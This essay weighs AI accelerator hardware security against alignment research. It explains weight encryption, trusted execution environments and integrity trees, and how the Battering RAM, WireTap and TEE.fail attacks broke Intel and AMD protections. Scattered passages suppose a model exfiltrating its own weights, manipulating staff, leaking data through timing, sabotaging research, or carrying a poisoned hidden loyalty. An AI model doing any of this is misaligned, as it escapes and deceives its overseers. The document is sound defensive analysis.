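# Is securing AI accelerator hardware worth the effort compared with alignment research, and who is able to build it?

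## The dispute and the background it needs

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an NVIDIA data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Developers train and run their largest models on many thousands of these chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. RAND, the American policy research institute, has called the weights "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work", since a thief gets the results of the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power. Accelerator security means building the chips, and the machines around them, so that a thief, a saboteur or the model itself cannot copy the weights out (exfiltration) or change what runs. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Both fields need scarce engineers, and people who fear a catastrophe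 from AI disagree about which field additional engineers should join.

A 2024 comment thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, contains a short version of the disagreement. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on how soon AI might match and then surpass human researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted a selection of quotations from it some days before publishing his own discussion, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), on 10 June. In one of the quoted lines, Aschenbrenner called for far stronger security against models that copy themselves out of their data centre, "from hardware encryption to many-key signoff".

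A reader found the line confusing and asked why encryption in hardware would be better than encryption in software. A second reader, called the advocate below, answered with a wish-list for a secure accelerator, and the two argued over whether such a chip could resist someone with physical access to the machine. The first reader, who said the subject was outside their field, ended up a sceptic. They suspected that the "benefit-to-effort ratio is higher elsewhere" and thought it better to make sure that the AI cannot read its own memory and is not trying to.

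The advocate conceded that accelerator security would probably be "full of holes" and that the technical competence to do better might not exist. Apple, the advocate said, was one of the few companies "even close to secure", and it had needed more than a decade of expensive lessons to get there. The advocate also agreed that alignment would be the harder problem, but still thought people should put in the effort on hardware.

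Between them the two readers touched on three claims that one can test:

1. Hardware protection blocks threats that matter.
2. Few organisations can build it well.
3. The same effort would do more good in alignment research.

The record of which real products have been broken and which have not can settle much of the claim about competence. The comparison with alignment is much harder to settle, because neither reader estimated what the hardware work would cost or how much risk it would remove. Calling alignment the harder problem doesn't show that an engineer's year is better spent on it, since a hard problem can absorb a lot of work and return little. A shortage of competence lowers the expected return on hardware work, but it doesn't show that the return elsewhere is higher. The question is also older than the thread. The forum's index of posts on *Computer Security & Cryptography* lists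 Wei Dai's "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" from 21 July 2012, when "friendliness" was the word for what people now call alignment.

Following the sceptic's advice would still mean spending part of the budget on chips. Alignment research can aim for an AI that does not *try* to read its own memory, but ensuring that it *cannot* requires isolation, a security engineering problem that is partly solved in hardware. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for confining a hostile model, is built around a hypervisor, the layer of control beneath an operating system that decides what a guest program may access. Ordinary processors already have hardware support for hypervisors, but *Guillotine* concludes that its hypervisor needs a different kind. The model and its supervising software would share almost none of the processor's inner workings, so that the model could not infer what the supervisor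 is doing from, for example, small delays in its own work. *Guillotine* is only a proposal, and weaker isolation may be enough for weaker models.

### What Aschenbrenner proposed

Aschenbrenner's essay argues for hardware protection twice, with a different adversary in mind each time. In the chapter on the security of AI companies, the adversary is a state, especially China. He worried most that a model able to do AI research would be stolen just as such models begin to speed up the development of their successors. The thief could then start the same process, and the leading developer would lose months it might otherwise have spent on safety. In this argument, security serves partly to give alignment research more time, so the two are harder to treat as alternatives than the LessWrong thread suggests.

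Chips are a small part of his long list of measures. Data centres for both training and serving models would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded to the standard of a secure military base. Staff would work in sealed rooms and undergo severe vetting, and several people would have to approve running any code (the "many-key signoff" in the quotation). The hardware measures are new advances in confidential computing and extreme scrutiny of the whole supply chain. He thought the work needed years of lead time and repeated rounds of design, and that private companies could not finish it without the government. For that last claim he relied on an unnamed security expert's estimate, so it carries limited weight.

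The line that started the thread comes from a later chapter, on keeping control of systems smarter than people, where the threat is the model itself. Aschenbrenner wanted several layers of defence that would hold if alignment failed, including an isolated cluster, monitoring, and deliberate limits on what a model can do. He did not think these would stop a true superintelligence, but he thought they would widen the margin for error.

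He also acknowledged the main weaknesses of the hardware measures. Attackers regularly get round hardware encryption through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power draw, so he thought nobody should rely on it alone. He also said that in 2024 the theft of research ideas was arguably more urgent than the theft of weights, and secure chips cannot stop an engineer from passing on an idea over dinner. He accepted that security might slow a company by about 10 per cent, and that a single firm in a race would be reluctant to accept this, but he argued that the country as a whole gains if every firm accepts the slowdown.

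### The path of the weights

The operator encrypts the model's weights on disk, so a thief who steals the disk can't read them. Both readers took this for granted. The problem that hardware can help with starts when a server has to use the weights, because some part of the machine must then hold the key.

The sceptic proposed an obvious attack, in which an attacker puts the encrypted weights on a second drive beside a doctored operating system, starts the machine from that drive, and lets the doctored system send the weights out. Secure boot exists to prevent this. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small, unchangeable program that the manufacturer built into the silicon. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program does the same for the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. The first program and the circuits and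 keys it relies on form the root of trust, which every later check depends on but which is not itself checked.

Checking signatures alone would not stop an attacker from starting an old version that the manufacturer signed but that has a known flaw, so makers of phones and game consoles burn fuses inside the chip to set a minimum version. Ordinary PCs have to run software from many sources and are often less strict. The advocate gave the example of BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. The PC will start another operating system, but it ties the disk key to a record of what has started, so the other system does not get the key.

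The owner of the weights may be in a different building or company from the chip. Before sending the key, the owner can use remote attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it runs, and the owner checks the signature against certificates from the manufacturer. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it has bugs. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip can also produce convincing statements for a machine with no protection.

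The key must also arrive somewhere safe, because whoever controls the operating system can read ordinary memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Confidential computing means running a whole workload inside TEEs so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter it. The advocate wanted accelerators to go further, with dedicated circuits that decrypt the key so that no software on the chip handles it. Cable television boxes receive the keys to paid programmes in a similar way.

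The weights pass from the disk through the server's main memory, over a link to the accelerator's own memory, and then in small blocks into the chip's caches and its registers, the storage cells beside the arithmetic units. Large models spread over many accelerators, which adds links between chips. Designers can keep the data encrypted on each of these stretches outside the chip, but the data must be unencrypted in the registers for the chip to compute with them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would remove that requirement, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of the servers that Apple built for AI, judged it still too slow for machine learning at the scale of a cloud service. Designers can still choose how much of the hardware and software around the registers the owner has to trust.

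The sceptic objected that someone who can read a server's memory chips can probably write to them too, and could rewrite the operating system while it runs. The advocate accepted that encryption alone does not prevent this. Even without the key, an attacker can put back old contents that were once valid (a replay attack). To detect this, the chip needs an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checks over memory with its root on the chip. The sceptic also saw that encrypting only the weights leaves another gap. In its simplest form, a layer of a model computes *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the input, *W* the table of weights and *y* the output. An attacker who observes enough pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*, so the intermediate results need the same protection as the weights. This complicates interpretability research, because researchers study a model by reading those results.

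None of this requires new science. The advocate was pessimistic because of how the principles fail in products. Designers sometimes lock a key in a protected box but let any caller use the box to decrypt data, or they leave in a debugging feature that reads the protected memory. An attacker can make a security check malfunction by disturbing the chip's voltage or clock at the right instant. The box may also hold so much code that it has exploitable bugs.

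### Four attackers

The value of these protections depends on who is attacking. A *remote intruder* breaks in over the network with a stolen password or a flaw in some program. TEEs help here because controlling the operating system no longer gives the intruder the keys. They help less if the flaw is in the program that serves the model, which runs inside the protected area and has legitimate access to the weights. Some of the best defences against this attacker don't involve the chip. The same LessWrong index lists a February 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt on preventing exfiltration with upload limits. The idea relies on the large size of the weights. At a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a terabyte of weights would take a hundred days to upload.

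The remote intruder may also be the most likely of the four. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, guard keys that many people would like to steal. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* ranks compromise from outside well ahead of physical theft. This is a practitioner's judgement about small keys in heavily guarded rooms, where physical theft may be rare because of the guards. The judgement still counts against a plan that spends most of its money on protecting the chip from physical attack.

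An *operator or insider with physical access* can remove a disk, or place an interposer between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. Memory encryption, integrity checks and tamper resistance (the ability of hardware to withstand, reveal or respond to physical attack) matter most against these attacks, and software can do little in their place. But if an insider whose job includes approving software signs a program that leaks the weights, secure boot will start it and remote attestation will report it as genuine. Many-key signoff addresses this by requiring several people to approve the software, as certificate authorities already do for their more sensitive operations.

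A *state that can reach the supply chain* tampers with the equipment before it arrives. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese factories for key components, many of them open to tampering for surveillance. Encryption between chips helps here, because a doctored circuit board that carries only ciphertext reveals little. The advocate thought that, with the right hardware, an owner would have to trust only TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, and its immediate suppliers. But it seems the owner would also have to trust the company that designs the chip, since it controls the keys behind the chip's root of trust. If the state has compromised the chip itself, secure boot and attestation can't be relied on.

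For that case, a rival approach leaves the accelerators unchanged. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes that nobody trusts the chips, and proposes guarding the communication links in and out of them with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections. By its author's estimate, the parts would cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the cluster. The design exists only on paper, and the estimate leaves out the inspectors' wages, but if it is even roughly right, physical security may not have to wait for a new generation of accelerators.

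The fourth attacker is *the model itself*. A model cannot directly read the memory that holds it, and it can act on the world only where software executes its outputs as commands. A model trying to copy its own weights would behave much like a remote intruder who already has access to the company's internal systems, or would persuade an employee to help. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a call for projects, therefore treats theft by outsiders and escape by the model as one field of work. TEEs and code signing limit what a model can reach after it has broken into the surrounding software. The advocate also wanted accelerators whose only outgoing connection leads to a second, supervising model, which would pass on the answers it judged safe. A model that controlled the code on its chip could still leak small amounts of data by hiding them in the timing of its messages.

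The larger limit of secure hardware is that it does not stop a model from doing harm through the access its developers gave it. The model could give them subtly wrong research results or write a flaw into the code they asked for, without needing to copy anything. Secure hardware also does not help if an attacker has poisoned the training data to give the model a hidden loyalty, because the chip will encrypt that model's weights, attest to the software around them and run them as it would any others.

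## Intel and AMD server chips: sound cryptography in products that were broken

Intel and AMD make the main processors in most servers, including many of those that hold AI accelerators. For about a decade, both companies have sold TEEs to customers who want to use a machine without trusting whoever runs it. Researchers have broken these products many times, but none of the attacks below broke a cipher. Some exploited mistakes elsewhere on the chip, and others worked because Intel and AMD chose to leave out certain protections. The most important of these protections is the integrity tree, which Intel sold for several years and then removed from its server chips.

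### How a chip protects memory it cannot trust

A processor reads and writes memory in small blocks, usually 64 bytes long. *Morphable Counters*, a 2018 paper by Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues on lower-overhead memory protection, describes the standard way to protect these blocks.

*Encryption* hides the contents. The chip feeds the block's address and a counter into a cipher with a secret key, which produces a string of random-looking bits, the pad. It then combines the pad with the data:

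*C* = *P* ⊕ pad(*K*, address, counter)

Here *P* is the data, *K* the key and *C* the encrypted block that goes to memory. The symbol ⊕ means that each 1 in the pad flips the matching bit of the data. The chip raises the counter at every write, so it never uses the same pad twice. If it did, an attacker could combine the two encrypted blocks with ⊕, and the pads would cancel out, leaving *P*₁ ⊕ *P*₂, which can reveal parts of both blocks of data.

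Encryption does not reveal tampering. An attacker who flips a bit of *C* flips the same bit of *P*, and the chip uses the altered data. The chip therefore stores an *authentication code* with each block, a short number that it computes from the data with a secret key. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the code and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and Saileshwar and colleagues estimate that forging a 54-bit code would take 500,000 years.

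Old contents still pass this check if the attacker restores them with their original code. Suppose a block records that an employee may use a certain key, and the company later withdraws the permission. An attacker who saved the earlier block and its code can put both back, and they will match. To prevent this, the chip calculates the code using the counter, which records how many times it has written the block. After the 17th write, the contents and code from the 16th no longer match.

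But there are far too many counters to fit on the chip, so they go into the same untrusted memory, and the attacker can put back the old data, code and counter together. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) points out that replaying counters can also break the encryption, because a chip that receives an old counter will reuse an old pad.

An *integrity tree* protects the counters. The chip packs many counters into a 64-byte node and gives the node its own authentication code, which depends on a counter one level up. The counters on that level are protected the same way, and so on up to a single root that never leaves the chip. If an attacker replaces a node with an old copy, its code no longer matches the counter above it. If the attacker also replaces the node above, the mismatch moves up a level, and at the top the attacker would have to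 alter the root inside the chip. The tree doesn't need to cover the data, since each data block's code already ties it to its counter.

### What the tree costs

An accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 GiB of memory, or 1.34 billion blocks of 64 bytes. An 8-byte code for each block takes 10 GiB, which is 12.5 per cent of the memory. The overhead of the counters and the tree depends on how many counters fit in a node. If each node holds 128, the blocks' own counters fill 10,485,760 nodes, and the levels above have 81,920, 640 and 5 nodes, followed by the root. Intel's original design held only 8 counters in each node.

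| For 80 GiB of memory | 128 counters per node | 8 counters per node |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, including the blocks' own counters | 5 | 11 |
| Space for counters and tree | 645 MiB (0.8%) | 11.4 GiB (14.3%) |
| Most nodes to fetch for one read | 2 | 6 |

The last row assumes that the chip keeps one level of 640 nodes in its own cache. Both trees have such a level, and it takes only 40 KiB. A cached node has already passed its check, so the chip can stop climbing the tree when it reaches one. Each node it fetches from below that level uses memory bandwidth that the program could have used for data.

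When a node holds 128 counters, each has only 3 bits, because the node's authentication code and a larger shared counter take up the rest of the space. A 3-bit counter overflows after 8 writes, and the chip must then encrypt all 128 blocks again with fresh counters. In simulations by Saileshwar and colleagues, a plain design of this kind ran 28 per cent slower than one with 64 counters per node. They therefore let the node change its format. When a program writes to only a few of the blocks, the node gives the space of the unused counters to the busy ones. When the program writes evenly to all of them, the chip raises a shared base value and lowers every small counter by the same amount, which makes room without any new encryption.

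With these changes, the 128-counter design ran 6.3 per cent faster on average than the 64-counter design, and up to 28.3 per cent faster. The 64-counter design is an earlier form of protected memory, and Saileshwar and colleagues put the gap between it and unprotected memory at 40 per cent. This implies that unprotected memory would still be roughly 30 per cent faster than their own design. Their 28 test workloads use memory heavily, so many ordinary programs would slow down less.

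They also assumed that the authentication codes required no extra fetches. Server memory modules have a spare chip for error correction, and the codes can share it and arrive with the data. This leaves less space for correcting errors, but in their analysis the failure rate did not change. When they stored the codes in ordinary memory instead, both the 64-counter and the 128-counter designs slowed by 29 per cent.

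AI workloads suit the scheme better than most of the workloads in these tests. One node of 128 counters covers 8 KiB of neighbouring data, and the node above it covers 1 MiB. An accelerator that reads a large table of weights from start to finish needs a new counter node only once every 128 blocks, which adds less than 1 per cent to the traffic. The weights also stay the same while a model answers queries, so their counters don't advance or overflow. A program that jumps around memory, such as one that follows links through a social network, may use only one counter from a node before it needs another node.

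The advocate in the LessWrong thread expected accelerators to lose negligible speed, for much the same reasons. The argument is plausible, but Saileshwar and colleagues simulated an ordinary four-core processor, so the advocate's figure for accelerators is an estimate rather than a measurement.

### Intel's tree and the failures around it

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep its secrets in an *enclave*, Intel's name for this kind of TEE. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains the memory protection in the first version, which appeared in Intel's Skylake processors. The design assumed that an attacker could read and change everything outside the processor package. Most of the integrity tree was in ordinary memory, with a small root on the chip. A later article, *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, describes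 the same engine as the first cryptographic protection of this kind in a widely deployed processor.

So Intel had solved the replay problem in a mass-market product, at least for a small region of memory. Attackers went after other parts of the processor, where data has to be unencrypted. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of the failures includes two attacks that did not have to defeat the memory encryption. In ÆPIC Leak, in 2022, researchers read stale enclave data, left from earlier transfers between the processor's caches, through the registers of the chip's interrupt controller. Downfall, in 2023, recovered data left over in the processor's internal registers.

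Other failures came from the system of certificates around the chip. SGX.Fail reported in 2022 that machines with known flaws still passed remote attestation as trusted months after the flaws became public. A customer who checked such a machine's signed statement would have sent secrets to hardware that attackers already knew how to break.

AMD has had similar trouble with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real server with others. In 2023 CacheWarp became the first software-only attack to defeat the integrity protection of SEV-SNP, the current form of SEV. It made the processor discard recent writes, so the virtual machine kept using old values. This was a replay attack that needed no device attached to the memory. Researchers have also got past SEV by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, which does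 require physical access.

### Why the server versions left the tree out

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021 but kept it on servers, with different memory protection. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues at Intel, 2025) gives the company's reasons. Intel first published the paper in March 2021.

Customers had begun to put entire applications into enclaves, and cloud companies wanted servers with several processors to act as one protected machine. The original tree did not scale well to this. Intel could have stored more counters on the chip, but the protected memory would have grown only in proportion. Adding a level to the tree would have multiplied the protected memory by eight, but it would also have required another fetch and more memory for counters. For a server with a tebibyte of protected memory, the counters and an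 8-way tree would take about 146 GiB.

Johnson and colleagues openly describe the choice as a trade-off between performance and security. They removed the tree, which left only a small encryption delay on each access. According to the researchers who later attacked these chips, the change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Without the tree, Intel needed another way to stop replay attacks by software. The danger was *aliasing*, where two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so a program barred from the protected address can reach its contents through the other. Intel marked each protected block with a spare bit in the error-correction storage, which catches access from outside the protected region. Trusted firmware checks for aliases within the region when the machine starts.

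These measures address attacks by software. Johnson and colleagues state in a table that the server design has no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. They add that the encryption keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, but not from one who watches it change.

That condition exists because the server chips use AES-XTS, which encrypts data based on its address but has no counter, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An observer can't decrypt the block directly but can tell when a value recurs. If a program handles only a few possible values, the observer can build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted data in this way.

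Using counters without an integrity tree was a possible compromise. Every write would get a fresh pad, so an observer would learn nothing from repeated values. But an attacker who could replay the counters could still defeat the protection, and the chip would still have to store and fetch the counters.

AMD's designs never had an integrity tree. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which both protect whole virtual machines, were built for large memories from the start. They rely mainly on the processor's access rules to stop other software from altering protected memory, and on encryption without counters to keep its contents secret.

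### The interposer attacks of 2025

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used an interposer to learn secrets from an enclave by observing which memory addresses it used, since the chip does not encrypt addresses (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that used far cheaper equipment.

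| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected machines | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including the ability to replay old contents |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 servers with Intel SGX | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 servers with Intel SGX or TDX, or AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

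DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. All three attacks need physical access to the server, even if only for long enough to install the device.

Battering RAM exploits the missing replay protection. Its interposer behaves normally during start-up, when the machine checks for duplicate addresses, and later redirects protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch", according to its makers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says that data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes could gain access to the motherboard, and that the attack leaves no trace. The same team carried out a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024 with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which Battering RAM bypasses.

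WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses the dictionary method to recover a genuine machine's attestation key by observation alone. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that with that key "any hacker" can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without protection.

TEE.fail extended WireTap to current servers. The researchers built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and read the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The researchers extracted an attestation key on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors while the machine still had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

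Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on AMD's Zen 5 servers by reading the memory's wires directly. OpenSSL's developers had written the relevant code so that its timing would not reveal the key, and AMD had added a feature that stops other software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but neither precaution prevents this kind of attack.

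The forged attestations affect NVIDIA's accelerators because NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. A customer has to check one signed statement about the processor and another about the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement and presented a genuine NVIDIA statement from a different computer. In applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX, both checks passed while the work ran unprotected. The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip or break its encryption, but the result could be just as bad for an AI developer. A developer who sends the key to its weights after such a check would be giving the key to the attacker.

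### Whether physical attacks belong in the threat model

Neither manufacturer treated the attacks as a flaw to fix. Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and cited the 2021 paper. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations against TEE.fail.

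Good arguments support this position. Intel had stated the limits four years earlier, in enough detail to predict both kinds of attack. An outsider would struggle to reach a server in a well-guarded building, attach a device and take over the operating system. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Physical attacks also don't reduce a TEE's value against a remote intruder.

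Excluding physical attacks is a problem because manufacturers sell these products to people who do not want to trust the operator, and the operator has physical access to every server in the building. Johnson and colleagues summarize the cloud operators' pitch as "we'll host your workloads, but you don't have to trust us". With these products, customers no longer have to trust every administrator with a password, but they still have to trust the guards, the technicians and the company that employs them.

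Some customers relied on more protection than Intel or AMD had promised. Chuang and colleagues attacked several blockchain services that let people run a server anywhere, provided it passed attestation. The server's owner has unlimited physical access to it and often a financial reason to cheat. One service, Secret Network, shared a single master key among all its servers, so extracting one server's private key was enough to expose the whole network's secrets.

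AI developers with guarded data centres are in a better position, but an attacker can still buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to impersonate protected hardware elsewhere. To steal a developer's weights this way, the attacker must also get the developer to send them to the wrong machine, perhaps with the help of an insider who controls the network. The developer can prevent this by accepting attestations only from processors it knows are in its own building. Intel recommends a version of this in which the owner shows which certificates belong to its servers. A company with its own servers can keep a list of these certificates fairly easily, but a customer who rents machines has to rely on the operator for it.

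Chuang and colleagues also reported changes of this kind as the main response in their 2026 poster. Several services had begun to check where a server was or to list the individual processors they would accept. Intel had indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption on existing chips by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions that manufacturers can change after sale. The researchers therefore expected interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

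Intel's newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds authentication codes to memory. It helps against Battering RAM, because that attack's cheap interposer can replay the data but not the codes, which are stored in the error-correction bits. A more elaborate device could in principle replay both. The mode doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which only read the memory.

A lasting fix would need new hardware, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues (2023), in *SecDDR*, consider integrity trees impractical for large memories and propose protecting the connection between processor and memory instead, so that an interposer there could no longer pass off old data as new. This would avoid the tree's extra fetches, but the owner would probably have to trust part of the memory module as well as the processor.

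### How much was incompetence

Intel deliberately left replay protection out of its server chips. Its engineers had already built the stronger design, knew what they were removing and published the consequences. They wanted more capacity with less overhead in speed and memory, and their customers ran all kinds of software, including programs that make scattered memory accesses, for which an integrity tree adds the most overhead. The Battering RAM attack is therefore not evidence that Intel did not know how to prevent replay.

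The attacks from inside the chip are better evidence for the advocate's pessimism. Neither company intended the flaws that let Intel's interrupt controller expose enclave data and AMD's processors bring back old values on request. Both have large security teams and had years of warnings, but serious flaws kept appearing. Part of the reason is that a general-purpose processor runs hostile software beside protected software, on shared circuits that designers have extended over decades. An accelerator that runs a single developer's code would have less untrusted software to guard against, although its drivers and firmware could still contain mistakes.

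Chuang and colleagues say that services using TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as the work of well-equipped laboratories. The cost of the equipment has fallen from $170,000 to less than $1,000, but even the higher price was a poor reason for confidence against a state, since $170,000 is trivial for an intelligence service and small next to the value of a frontier model's weights.

An AI developer could reasonably ask for a different trade-off from the one Intel made in 2021. It has more to lose than most server customers, and reading weights in long sequential stretches should reduce the overhead of an integrity tree. Intel's first version of SGX is evidence that a large chip company can build the memory protection. Keeping the data safe inside the chip is harder, and neither Intel nor AMD has managed that for long.

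## Apple's devices and AI servers: what more than a decade of work achieved

Apple is the advocate's main example of a company that learned to build secure hardware. It designs the processor, operating system and device together, and its customers lose their devices, carry them across borders and sometimes try to break into them. Since 2024 it has also run AI servers on its own chips. Its record therefore covers both hostile software on the chip and attackers with physical access to the machine, the two problems that Intel and AMD struggled with.

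Apple's security needs differ somewhat from an AI developer's, though. Apple succeeds if an attack becomes so expensive that only a government would pay for it, and only to target a few people, whereas an AI developer loses control of its weights if they leak even once.

### A separate processor for the keys

Since the iPhone 5s in 2013, Apple's phones have kept their most important keys in the Secure Enclave, a small processor on the main chip with its own start-up code and operating system. According to Apple's Platform Security guide, each Enclave contains a random number, set at manufacture, that it can use in calculations but no software can read. The phone derives the keys to its files from both this number and the owner's passcode. A thief who copies the phone's storage can't try passcodes on a faster computer, because every guess has to go through that phone's Enclave.

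Apple tunes the calculation to take about 80 milliseconds per guess. Without any other protection, a thief could try all million six-digit codes in 22 hours. The main obstacle is the waiting time, which the Enclave lengthens after repeated wrong guesses. A flaw in the Enclave's software could therefore greatly weaken the protection.

Since the A11 chip of 2017, the Enclave has also had an integrity tree that protects its part of main memory against replay attacks, a protection Intel removed from its server chips. The tree adds little overhead because the Enclave needs little memory.

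Outside the Enclave, secure boot loads an operating system that runs only programs signed by Apple or by a developer Apple has approved. This rule dates from the App Store's opening in 2008. An attacker's main options are to find a flaw in the start-up chain or in a program Apple has approved.

This design protects small secrets well. But once the owner unlocks the phone, the main processor reads photos and messages in ordinary memory, outside the Enclave. An accelerator serving a model similarly has to work on decrypted weights, so attacks on phones in use are better evidence about the safety of weights than attacks on locked phones.

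Researchers have published failures of both kinds:

| Failure | What the attacker needed | What the attacker obtained | What the attacker did not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkm8 (2019), iPhone 4S to iPhone X | The phone and a cable | Control from the first start-up code | Keys in the Secure Enclave, on models that had one |
| Secure Enclave flaw (claimed in 2020), older chips | Probably the phone itself | Possibly the Enclave's keys | Unclear |
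| Operation Triangulation (2023), iPhones | The ability to send the phone a message | Control of the phone in use, including recordings and location | Control that lasted through a restart |
| GoFetch (2024), M-series Macs | A malicious program on the same Mac | Other programs' encryption keys | Keys that stay in the Secure Enclave |
| usbliter8 (2026), iPhone XS to iPhone 11 | The phone and a small circuit board | Control from the first start-up code | The owner's files, or direct access to the Enclave |
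| Calif's exploit (2026), M5 Macs | An ordinary account on the Mac | Full administrative control | Keys in the Secure Enclave, which Calif did not attack |

### Start-up code that Apple cannot repair

Secure boot on an iPhone starts from a program that Apple can't repair after manufacture. Trend Micro's *Permanent Jailbreak on iPhones Possible Using Checkm8 Unpatchable Exploit* reports that a researcher known as axi0mX found a flaw in this program, called checkm8. CERT/CC, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, lists every chip from the A5 to the A11 as affected, which means Apple put the same flaw into seven generations of new chips over six years.

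In June 2026 Paradigm Shift, a European security firm, published a similar exploit for the next two chip generations, the A12 and A13, and named it usbliter8 after a bug in the chips' USB controller. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) explains that the A11 is not vulnerable because its software resets the controller after every packet of data, which happens to prevent the fault. The A14 and later chips are not vulnerable because they set up a memory protection correctly. The A12 therefore removed the checkm8 flaw but introduced another. Together, the two exploits cover every iPhone generation from 2011 to 2019.

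The attack needs little equipment. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the attacker must have the phone, put it into a maintenance mode and connect a microcontroller board. Such boards sell for a few dollars. Once the board is connected, the exploit finishes in under two seconds.

According to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, Apple said in its defence that it had fixed the problem in newer chips years before the research appeared, and that the exploit does not give access to files, photos or messages. Both points are fair, but Apple kept using the A13 after the A14 came out. A list by a MacRumors reader includes an iPad from September 2021 and a monitor from March 2022, so some affected products are only four or five years old.

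The damage was limited because Apple had not relied on a single root of trust. The Enclave boots from its own code, and an attacker who controls the main processor still has to extract the file keys from the Enclave. Paradigm Shift warned that usbliter8 opens more routes for attacking the Enclave but did not claim to have broken it. An accelerator with a similar flaw would run whatever software a technician loaded, and the flaw would last until the operator replaced the chip. The weights on disk would still be safe if a second, independent processor held their key and released it only to approved software.

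The evidence on the Enclave itself is thin. Apfelpatient, a German-language Apple site, reports that researchers decrypted the Enclave's firmware in 2017, which let them study how it worked, but they obtained no private keys. It also reports that a Chinese team, Pangu, later claimed to have found a permanent flaw in the hardware. *Hackers Found An Unpatchable Weakness In A Security Feature* (Acharya, 2020) covered the same claim in August 2020. The reports describe what the flaw might allow, but no theft of keys, and say that only some devices have it. This evidence suggests that the Enclave has had flaws but has held up better than the processor around it.

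### Protecting a phone in use

Most attacks on a running phone begin with *memory corruption*, in which a bug makes a program write past the end of a block of memory it was allocated, or keep using the block after releasing it. An attacker who can arrange what is in the neighbouring memory may be able to change the program's behaviour, and perhaps take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the program was genuine when it started.

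Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* traces the company's hardware defences against such attacks to the A12 chip of 2018, which introduced pointer authentication. The processor attaches a short signature to an address before storing it and checks the signature before using the address again. An attacker who overwrites the address can't easily forge the signature. With usbliter8, this protection made the A13 much harder to attack than the A12, although Paradigm Shift eventually got past it.

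Pointer authentication also had a flaw that let an attacker test signatures without crashing the program. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. When Apple's chips checked a signature during this early execution, the timing differed slightly depending on whether the signature was right.

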